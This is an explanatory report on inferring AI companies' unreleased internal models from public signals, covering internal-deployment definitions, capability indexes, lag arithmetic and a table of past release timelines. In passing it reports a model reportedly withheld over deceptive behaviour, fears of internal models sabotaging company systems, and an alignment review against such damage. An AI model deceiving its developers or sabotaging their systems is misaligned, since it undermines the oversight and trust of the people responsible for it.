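# Inferring competitors' unreleased AI models from public signals

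## What an unreleased model is and why companies keep some models internal

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that Alpöge used an unreleased "research" version, which customers could not buy.

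Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Google (the maker of Gemini) have their own staff use new models before selling them, and some models never go on sale. Competitors want to know what these internal models can do so they can tell how far behind they are, and governments want to know what could go wrong. Anyone who forecasts AI progress from public models alone may be working from old information. Outsiders cannot test an internal model, so they infer its abilities from release dates, anonymous tests, leaked names, early results, purchases of computing hardware and remarks by staff.

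### From training run to product

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer gradually adjusts these numbers so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text and other data. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Outsiders may see the data centre or hear about the chip order, but they normally learn nothing about the training run itself, not even whether it went well.

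Further training turns the predictor into something people can use. Developers show it examples of good answers and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward for success strengthens the behaviour that led to it. They also train it to refuse dangerous requests. Outsiders can't see any of this training, and it has no natural end. A company can keep training one model for months, or make several products from a single pretrained model.

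While developing a model, the company saves intermediate versions, called snapshots, and staff begin to use them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary on the European Union's AI law, collects examples from system cards, the technical reports that companies publish alongside a model. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and use spread over time. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 mentions internal use of a "pre-final version".

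By this point internal deployment has begun, meaning the company's own staff and systems are using the model, whether or not the company ever releases it. Law and policy papers define internal deployment slightly differently. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, counts a system as internally deployed once it is available for "access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same wording but also requires that the system be in operation and producing value, which separates deployment from development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) has a narrower definition, limited to models that carry out "privileged tasks" inside a lab. A snapshot that three engineers try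 out for an afternoon counts as deployed under Apollo's definition but as still in development under Kwon and Casper's, so anyone measuring how long a model stayed internal has to say which definition sets the start date.

Safety testing overlaps with internal use. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe a period of weeks or months in which a company tests, evaluates and revises a model that its staff already have. Outsiders usually read about the tests afterwards, in the system card. Stix and colleagues point out that a company can use a model internally before adding any safeguards, and that researchers commonly use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. Safeguards also tend to reduce capability somewhat. So even when a company releases the model its staff have been using, the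 public version may refuse more requests and be slightly less capable.

The company can then release the model in two ways. In a limited release, selected outside partners, such as security firms or large customers, get access. The public may hear about the release but seldom sees what the partners found. In a general release, any customer can use the model through an app or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. Outsiders can test the model as they please only at this stage.

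Kwon and Casper write that a released model produces user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors, while an internal one produces no outside signals, and information leaves the company only when the company chooses. This fairly describes a regulator's position but is a little too strong as a general rule, because some information does get out, in fragments and at second hand. Mills attributes a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to unreleased models, and no company would have chosen to reveal its models that way. Her article also draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates.

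Kwon and Casper also observe that internal models don't need fixed versions, which is a bigger problem for anyone trying to estimate what a company has. Customers want a version that stays the same from one week to the next, so a company has to fix, name and date the product it releases. Staff can retrain an internal model on company data, connect it to other systems or split it into variants without ever declaring a new version. "The best internal model" on a given day may be a dozen related snapshots, each better at something different.

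An unreleased model may be far more capable than a company's released models or only about as capable. Mills's sources say that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than anything they have released. Yet Anthropic said that the team of AI agents that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran on an internal research model "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1", a released model. Both statements can be true, because a company has many internal models at once. Labels do little to distinguish them. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) credited an August result to an "unreleased research version of Claude". Mills used almost the same phrase in November, but an outsider can't tell from the wording whether it was the same model.

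### Reasons to hold a model back

Often the model isn't ready for release. Employees will put up with a tool that crashes or behaves oddly, and they can ask the person who built it for help. Paying customers need reliability, content filters and documentation. Stix and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in these for internal use, so a model can be very capable and still not be ready for customers.

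A model that is ready to sell can also be too dangerous to release. Maheshwari and colleagues give the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced cyberattack abilities, which staff had for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) suggest using such an interval as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers can get anything similar. Mills reports that by November 2026 many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some wanted training to stop altogether. Withholding a model removes only part of the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Delaney and Acharya worry about theft and sabotage of internal models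 that have access to their company's code.

The cost of serving a model to customers is another reason to keep it internal. Every answer takes up time on expensive chips, and the cost rises with the size of the model and the length of its reasoning. The Fermat project consumed about six billion tokens (the word fragments in which models write) in a little under two weeks, or roughly 5,000 a second for a single task. A company can pay for that once as an experiment, but offering it to every subscriber would cost far more and tie up chips that could be training the next model.

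Selling access to a model also helps competitors. A rival can send it many questions, collect the answers and train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. The copy is usually weaker than the original, but it costs far less than developing the same abilities independently. Keeping a model internal prevents rivals from distilling it or measuring what it can do.

The most consequential reason to keep a model internal is its value for the company's own research. Delaney and Acharya made this the centre of their account of a "hidden frontier" in August 2025. They argue that if a model can do the work of software engineers and researchers, selling it gives competitors the same tool that would speed up the company's own progress. They point to Google, which encouraged its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on proprietary data. A few months earlier, Stix and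 colleagues had gone further, arguing that AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive labour a lab employs, and that a company that could expand from hundreds of them to the equivalent of tens of millions might gain more from doing so than from selling licences. A lead in research would then produce a larger lead, which would give the leading company a strong reason to keep its models internal.

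Executives' statements partly support this account. Kwon and Casper quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on Claude's "very active role in designing the next Claude", and cite OpenAI's goal of a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. But the conclusion that companies will stop selling their best models is based on their incentives, and its proponents had little evidence to check it against. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they found only limited public evidence about internal use. A year and a half after their primer, Mills still described ending public releases as something people in the companies were debating.

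### The pressure to sell

The main pressure to release models is financial. Stix and colleagues describe selling access to models as the industry's current business model, and the economics favour selling widely. Delaney and Acharya put the cost of a leading training run at close to $1 billion in 2025. The company spends that money before the model has any customers, and a model kept internal earns none of it back directly. The model also loses commercial value quickly, since a rival may release something better the next month. Anthropic now has shareholders to satisfy too, having raised $81 billion on the stock market in the week of the Riemann announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Some employees told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety, a fear that makes sense only if the pressure to release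 is strong.

Release also lets outside users find faults that a company's testers miss, and a successful launch attracts customers, staff and investors. Mills describes a compromise under discussion, in which companies keep their most capable models internal and offer outsiders products built on them for science, mathematics or business.

Companies balance these pressures differently. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has said that it will have one product, a safe superintelligence, which is an AI well beyond human ability. Stix and colleagues infer that every model it builds before then will probably stay internal. Observers therefore have no release history to extrapolate from. The other companies have release histories, but delays are hard to interpret. Six months without a release may mean that a model is alarming, that it costs too much to run, or that the app isn't finished.

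### Who is watching

Rival developers and outside analysts work from many of the same public facts, but rivals also have internal models of their own. A rival knows how much its latest snapshot improved on its last product, how long its safety tests take and what it can train with a given number of chips, and it can assume, with some risk, that a competitor's experience is similar. It also hires the competitor's former employees, who owe their old employer confidentiality but still bring a sense of what is feasible. Rivals have little reason to publish their estimates, so the best-informed guesses are mostly private.

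Outside analysts include research groups, journalists, investors and government officials. Unlike a rival company, they have no internal models of their own to compare against, and they tend to see a model only after someone has announced or leaked it. But they can compare companies without a stake in the answer, and a reporter may have sources in several of them. Some officials also receive confidential reports. California's law on advanced AI, for example, requires large developers to submit quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper stress that these summaries leave out the underlying test data and that the state cannot independently verify them.

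### Benchmarks and capability indexes

Both groups usually measure a model's capability with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. The tasks might be mathematics problems, bugs to fix in real software or questions about biology, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. A score applies only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. A model can score higher if it has more time to reason, more attempts or access to a search engine, or if its training data happened to contain the questions. Once the best models all score above 95%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

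A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, is the example that matters most for comparing models over time. It does not simply average the percentages, because models have taken different tests and 60% on a hard one may mean more than 90% on an easy one. It gives each model a capability *c*, and each benchmark a difficulty *d* and a steepness *s*, and assumes that they produce the score in this way:

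expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For example, if a benchmark has difficulty 140 and steepness 0.1 (invented numbers), a model with capability 150 should score about 73%, and one with capability 160 about 88%. A computer searches for the values of capability (*c*), difficulty (*d*) and steepness (*s*) that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared on one scale, provided that other models' scores link their tests.

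Under this formula, very high and very low scores also give little information about a model's capability. The curve is almost flat near 100%, so models at 190 and 200 would get 99.3% and 99.8% on that benchmark, a difference that a few badly worded questions could hide. Outsiders often have no scores for an unreleased model, and when they do, they may have only one or two that the company selected.

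## Three measures of the gap: time, capability and information

When someone says an AI company is "three months ahead" of what the public can use, they may mean that its staff have had the newest model for three months. They may instead mean that this model beats the public one by as much as AI usually improves in three months, or that employees already know what outsiders will learn three months from now. One of these gaps can be large while another is zero.

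The internal lag is the time between a single model's first internal use and its general release. A limited release to partners does not end it. The start is often hard to date. Pistillo writes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, counts about seven months from the end of pretraining. The choice of start date matters more for Claude Mythos Preview. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, dated the model from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access, although the system card says staff were using it from 24 February. Outsiders don't know whether the February version was the one Anthropic tested for the card.

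A company's unseen margin on a given date is how far its best internal model is ahead of its best generally released one, in points on a capability index. Epoch AI set the scale of its index, the ECI, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points roughly matched a doubling of a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate, a margin of 8 points would mean the internal model's time horizon was about three times as long as the released model's.

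Mythos Preview's time lag has no end date, because Anthropic never put the model on general release, but the capability margin it gave Anthropic's staff closed within four months. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161. Anthropic's best public model in February, Claude Opus 4.6, scores about 155 in Epoch AI's data, so the margin was about 6 points. Claude Opus 4.8 roughly halved it on 28 May, and Claude Fable 5 closed it on 9 June. The 90% interval on scaling01's estimate is 158 to 166, so the starting margin could have been anywhere from 3 to 11 points. The calculation also leaves out any better internal model that outsiders never heard about.

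The information advantage depends on the person. Buck imagines two ways of learning more about AI, either taking a job at a leading company or owning a crystal ball that shows everything one would otherwise know *n* months from now. The advantage is the value of *n* at which the two are equally useful. Buck guesses 2.5 months for a well-connected researcher who hears a lot of gossip. For someone who relies on newspapers, *n* would be larger.

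Much of this advantage has little to do with how good the models are. Buck thinks the most important inside knowledge is about safety training and how it works in practice, with capabilities second and technical advances last. But insiders mostly learn about their own employer, which may keep some projects from them. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it. When Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results in April, outsiders learned roughly how good the model was, but the public still couldn't use it. Conversely, just after a company releases its best model, the capability gap may be zero, but employees still know how the next training run is going.

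### How a lag becomes a margin

Suppose a company releases every model exactly three months after staff start using it. The best public model today is then the best internal model of three months ago, and the unseen margin is whatever the company has gained internally since. Over a long period, this gives:

average unseen margin = internal lag × rate of progress

For example, say the company finishes a better model every four months and gains 2 index points a month, so that each model is 8 points better than the last. It finishes one at the start of January and another at the start of May. With invented scores, the year looks like this:

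| Period | Best internal model | Best released model | Unseen margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 158 | 150 | 8 |
| April | 158 | 158 | 0 |
| May to July | 166 | 158 | 8 |
| August | 166 | 166 | 0 |

The margin is 8 points for three months out of four and zero for the fourth, so it averages (3 × 8 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 6 points, which is the three-month lag times 2 points a month. But it is never 6 on any given day. In April, an analyst with perfect information would find that the company had nothing better than its public model. In May, with no change in the company's release policy, the analyst would find a margin of 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

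The steps are smaller across the whole industry because several companies take turns in the lead. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives a median stay of about seven weeks at the top of the ECI since February 2024. If every company had a three-month lag, the public would usually be one or two changes of leader behind, and the industry's margin would seldom fall to zero.

Suppthe rate of progress doubles to 4 points a month while the lag stays at three months. If the company still finishes a model every four months, each one is 16 points better than the last. The margin is 16 points for three months and zero for one, an average of 12. If it instead makes 8-point improvements every two months, it finishes each new model before releasing the previous one, so the margin alternates between 16 and 8 points. The average is again 12, twice what it was at 2 points a month with the same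 lag.

AI progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI's trend rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. It has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. An average lag of three months would have meant a gap of 1.5 points on the old trend and means 3.5 on the new one. The speed-up may not apply to every kind of task, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found it on three measures but not on a fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

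The formula also requires the company's internal rate of progress, which outsiders can't see. The public rate is a fair substitute only while the lag stays constant. Suppose the company in the example gradually lengthens its lag from three months to six over a year. Its internal models gain 24 points in that time, but its public models gain only 18. An analyst who multiplies the old lag by the public rate gets a margin of 4.5 points, when the true average is now 12. Withheld models already affect such estimates. For example, scaling01 put Anthropic's progress at 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it.

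Outsiders can check the arithmetic on the gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed ones, because they can measure both. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, however, four months of progress comes to less than 5 points. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch AI treated an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the time gap grew to six months, which is equivalent to 7 points and close to the 8 that Epoch AI measured.

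The choice of benchmarks can matter even more than the rule for catching up. *How far behind are open models?* estimates the same kind of gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks, which developers have less opportunity to train for.

A competitor can measure the gap in months by looking backward or forward. scaling01 did both for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. The backward gap was four to five months, the time since American companies had released models of about the same level. The forward gap was 11 months, the time from Mythos Preview's launch to March 2027, when the Chinese trend was projected to reach that model's estimated score. The forward figure is a forecast and much less certain, but unlike the backward figure, it can reflect withheld models. Mythos Preview did not affect the backward figure because Kimi K3 was far below its level.

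### A general lead and a lead in one field

Models are better in some fields than others, so a company can have a large unseen lead in one field and almost none overall. Epoch AI calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155, which does mathematics as well as expected of a 160-point model but does less well elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found such differences between fields in Anthropic's models, though the mathematics shortfall in Opus 4.6 and 4.7 was under a point.

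Suppose a company's public model scores 160 both in general and in mathematics, while its internal model scores 162 in general and 172 in mathematics. The unseen margin is 2 points overall and 12 in mathematics. If the company announces a series of difficult proofs, outsiders learn a good deal about the margin in mathematics but very little about the overall margin. They can't assume that the model is equally far ahead at writing software or designing drugs. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score on a general index despite being very capable in its own field.

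Epoch AI calculates a general score only for models with at least four benchmark results, and unreleased models often have fewer. An early version of Mythos Preview, for example, has a cybersecurity score but no general score. The field indexes also can't supply separate rates of progress for the formula, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

Safeguards can also create a lead in one field, even when the company sells the same underlying model to everyone. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners on the same day. They are the same model, but Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier detects such a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable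 5 sessions involve no switch to Opus 4.8, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5.

The general margin between the two is therefore close to zero. In cybersecurity, users of Fable 5 get the abilities of Opus 4.8 at best, and when Anthropic blocked the flagged requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on its cyberattack tests. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers about building cutting-edge AI, which is probably where a rival would most like to use it. The 95% figure reflects what customers usually ask for, so it is a poor guide to these fields. The general ECI would also miss most of the cybersecurity gap, because it includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks.

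### Prototypes, unfinished models and extra computation

In 2025 OpenAI announced a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* quotes OpenAI researchers describing a general-purpose model that "thinks for hours", with no release planned in the coming months. Delaney and Acharya point out that OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August but kept the Olympiad model internal. The launch ended GPT-5's internal lag, but OpenAI still had an unseen margin, at least in mathematics.

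OpenAI planned to release a successor instead, which The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* expected within months. A successor can close the margin, but it doesn't end the prototype's own lag. Such a lag is best recorded as "at least so many months". Leaving prototypes out would make the average lag look too short, because it would drop the models that companies held longest.

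A model that is too expensive to offer to customers also counts towards the margin, as long as staff use it. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. scaling01 suspects that Fable 5 is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. A distilled model has its own internal lag, and the margin that remains after its release is the ability lost in distillation.

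An unfinished model keeps improving while staff use it. An OpenAI researcher tried a model that was still in training on First Proof, a set of research problems in mathematics, and it solved two. After more training, it solved at least three more by OpenAI's own estimate. The internal lag can start with the first version that staff use, but the margin on any date should be measured using the version that existed then. Otherwise an analyst credits the early version with abilities it didn't have yet. In the four-month example, if the new model starts level with the public one and gains its 8 points evenly over three months of internal use, the average margin is 3 points instead of 6.

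A company can also get better results by giving a model more computation for each problem. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that this can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training alone would suggest. It proposes that companies disclose what share of their internal computation goes to such models. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7 points and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation for each answer, at 161.7. The uncertainty intervals overlap, but taken at face value, the difference equals about two and a half months of progress on the current trend.

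If the company runs a public model this way, the unseen margin is zero because customers have the same model, even if they can't or won't pay for as much use of it. Anthropic's Fermat proof is close to this case because the company considered the internal model roughly comparable to a released one. At Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, the project's six billion tokens would cost at most $300,000, which a large company could spend on one theorem but few mathematicians could.

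Sometimes a result comes from both an unreleased model and an unusual amount of computation. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and each result took on average about three hours of the computation behind ChatGPT Pro, its expensive subscription. To measure the gap between this model and the best public one, someone would have to give the public model the same problems and the same three hours of computation. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result, which would make that comparison possible.

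## How long past models stayed internal

Estimating today's unseen margin from an internal lag requires knowing how long companies usually hold a model before release. Past releases offer some guidance, but companies seldom publish the date when staff first used a model, so the table below uses whatever start date is public in each case. "At least" means the true lag is probably longer, because someone inside the company had the model before the start date or the company still hasn't released it.

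| Model | Start event | End event | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | General release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's reasoning work | Reports of "Q*", November 2023 | Release of o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers get access, early March 2024 | Release, 13 May 2024 | At least 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | Outside testers get access, 3 September 2024 | Release, 12 September 2024 | At least 9 days |
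| OpenAI's olympiad model | Gold-medal result, mid-2025 | No release traced | Unfinished |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers get access, 10 July 2025 | Release, 7 August 2025 | At least 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testers get access, 22 September 2025 | Release, 29 September 2025 | At least 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testing begins, 13 November 2025 | Release, 24 November 2025 | At least 11 days |
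| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers get access, 24 January 2026 | Release, 5 February 2026 | At least 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Limited release, 7 April 2026 | 42 days, with no general release |
| First Mythos-class model for the public | Internal use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | General release of Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Internal use by 15 July 2026 | No release planned as of 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days, unfinished |
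| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI discloses internal test results, 7 August 2026 | Phased release begins, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Release reportedly cancelled, September 2026 | Unknown |

### Where the dates come from

The GPT-4 row starts at the end of pretraining because Buck counts from there. Staff can't do much with a model before then, so GPT-4's internal lag was at most about seven months. Pistillo's figure of six months for its internal availability is within that limit.

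In November 2023, the name Q* was circulating for OpenAI research that led to o1, the company's first reasoning model. Buck counts ten months from then to o1's release in September 2024 and notes that the work may be older. The released model was almost certainly newer than whatever existed that November, so ten months is how long OpenAI kept the method to itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI models can do on their own, received o1-preview nine days before launch. The table therefore lists the launch twice, at ten months and at nine days, but neither figure measures how long the released model stayed internal. Buck has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the technique, which suggests that even a leading lab can be badly wrong about what its rivals have.

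The dates for outside testers come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which Claude Opus 4.6 researched from public documents and miclchen spot-checked. These dates set a minimum for the lag, because a company needs a working model before it can send one to METR, Apollo Research or the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and its own staff will normally have tried it by then. The testers may also have had an earlier version than the one customers got. For GPT-4o, they tested a series of snapshots and continued for more than a month after the launch.

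OpenAI's olympiad model is hard to trace because sources disagree about what it was. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. Delaney and Acharya treat it as a separate model that OpenAI kept internal. An analyst might record a lag of a few weeks under the first account, but the lag has no end date yet under the second. The table follows the second account because OpenAI did not plan an early release of the model.

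### Mythos Preview and the models after it

Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline of any withheld model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that the model would be unusually capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour alignment review, its first before internal use, to check whether the model might damage the company's own systems. It then opened an early version to widespread internal use on 24 February. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April, 42 days after widespread internal use began, Anthropic announced a limited release to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic says its published safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model, so another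 company with the same model and similar rules could have sold it in April.

The public waited another 63 days, until Anthropic put Fable 5 on general release on 9 June (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). That was 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a new model, so the 105 days are how long the public waited for a model of that class, and Fable 5's own internal lag was probably shorter. The card mentions "extensive internal use" before the release but doesn't give a start date.

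The end date is also less certain than it looks. Fable 5's launch on 9 June didn't end the wait for cybersecurity work, because Fable 5 sends those requests to an older model. Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 some time after the launch and later restored it. Mythos Preview itself had not reached general release by 5 December, 284 days after staff first used it. It probably never will, since Anthropic offered its partners Mythos 5 in June as an upgrade at less than half the price.

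The record for OpenAI's next large model is less exact. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a model named Astra. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules. Its *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, reported a delay of several weeks to parts of the model's development and release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, but *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a release in stages, so that date is the earliest defensible end of the model's internal period.

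OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no start date for Astra's internal use. It describes an initial period of restricted internal deployment, after which OpenAI made Astra models more widely available to staff as coding agents. Even with both dates, an analyst would have to choose which stage to count from. The same choice applies to Mythos Preview, because 24 February is when *widespread* internal use began.

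### Why the table doesn't give a typical lag

The lag between a model's training and release can change by months depending on the start date used, even when the company supplies the information. In January 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained "Sonnet" nine to twelve months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. The lag was about two to five months if he meant the first and about six to nine if he meant the second. He also didn't say whether "trained" meant pretraining or the whole process.

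Companies also choose which dates to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI explained the timing of Mythos Preview and Astra because they considered the models dangerous and wanted to justify their response. Ordinary upgrades needed no justification, so for Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 the table has only the date when testers got access. As miclchen points out, many other models went through outside testing of undisclosed length, and the table omits them. The models with good dates are therefore mostly the ones companies held longest, and a simple average of them would overstate the normal lag.

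Disclosure also affects which models people remember as withheld. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator thezvi called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, that a company initially did not release to the public at all. This is true only if we count just the models that had a formal launch. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had announced its olympiad result but withheld the model that produced it.

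Leaving out unreleased models pushes the error in the other direction. Statisticians call these models' lags right-censored, meaning that each has lasted at least this long but its end date is unknown.

Suppose an analyst tracks nine hypothetical models. Companies released five of them after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 months of internal use. The other four are still internal after 3, 5, 8 and 9 months. The median lag for the five released models is 3 months. If the analyst counts the other four as released today, the median for all nine is 4 months. That is still too low, because the four unreleased models' lags are still growing.

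The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which keeps an unfinished model in the count for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops it. At each release, the analyst works out what fraction of the models that had lasted that long stayed internal, and multiplies the fractions together:

| Months of internal use | Models still in the count | Released at this point | Estimated share still internal afterwards |
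|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 = 89% |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 89% × 7/8 = 78% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 78% × 6/7 = 67% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 67% × 4/5 = 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 53% × 2/3 = 36% |

The count drops from 7 to 5 after the third month because one model was released and another has been internal for only three months so far, so it provides no data on the fourth. The new median is 6 months, when the estimated share falls below half. This is twice the median from the finished cases.

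The method assumes that a model still internal after three months has the same prospects of release as any other model that stayed internal that long. This is often false for AI models, because the company may already have decided never to release it. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic explains that it routinely trains many exploratory versions it does not intend to release. If an analyst counted all of these, more than half of the models counted might never come out, leaving no median lag to estimate. It makes more sense to estimate the lag only for models a company means to sell, and to treat whether others exist as a separate question.

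Even then, the analyst can count only the unfinished models that outsiders know about. Model 2 is in the table because Anthropic described it in a risk report. A company that has said nothing about its unfinished models will seem to have short lags, and the Kaplan–Meier method can't correct for that.

### The dispute over whether lags are growing

Buck thinks competition has shortened the time models stay internal. When OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, its lead was large enough that it could wait seven months to release the model, and he doubts it could wait that long again. In his view, companies now release most models fairly soon after they finish training and testing them, so employees learn about new capabilities only a little before everyone else.

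The dates for outside testers seem to support him. The minimum lag falls from ten weeks for GPT-4o to four for GPT-5, and to less than two for the three Claude models. But these dates mainly show when a company brought the testers in. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most such evaluations. A company that gives testers three days may be releasing models faster, or it may be doing the same internal work and leaving less time for outsiders. For example, METR had only six days to test o1-preview, after OpenAI had worked on the method for at least ten months.

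Since spring 2026, companies have clearly kept some models internal longer because of the danger they posed. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities, and OpenAI delayed Astra for the same reason. In late September, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped its next release because the model did not meet safety standards. In *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, Hale (2026) expected a delay instead. If Hale was right, GPT-6.1 is an unfinished case like the four in the example. If OpenAI cancelled the release, GPT-6.1 has no internal lag and belongs with the models that never come out.

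These cases are consistent with companies still caring about speed. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, and it accepted safeguards that also block harmless requests because better ones would have taken longer. Competition and danger both influenced the date, and the interval for that class of model was about three and a half months, half of GPT-4's.

The other argument for longer lags is that a model able to speed up AI research is worth more to its owner than to any customer. Field and colleagues asked researchers about this in August and September 2025. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25, including 11 current or former employees of leading AI companies. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, some because they expected companies to differ.

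Protecting a competitive advantage came up in 12 of the interviews and the shortage of computing power in 10. One participant thought $100,000 of computation might do research work worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling that computation to customers would be a waste. Financial pressure to release models also came up in 10 interviews. A start-up founder argued that people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and must show investors growing revenue. Participants in seven interviews thought a government might stop a company from keeping such a model to itself.

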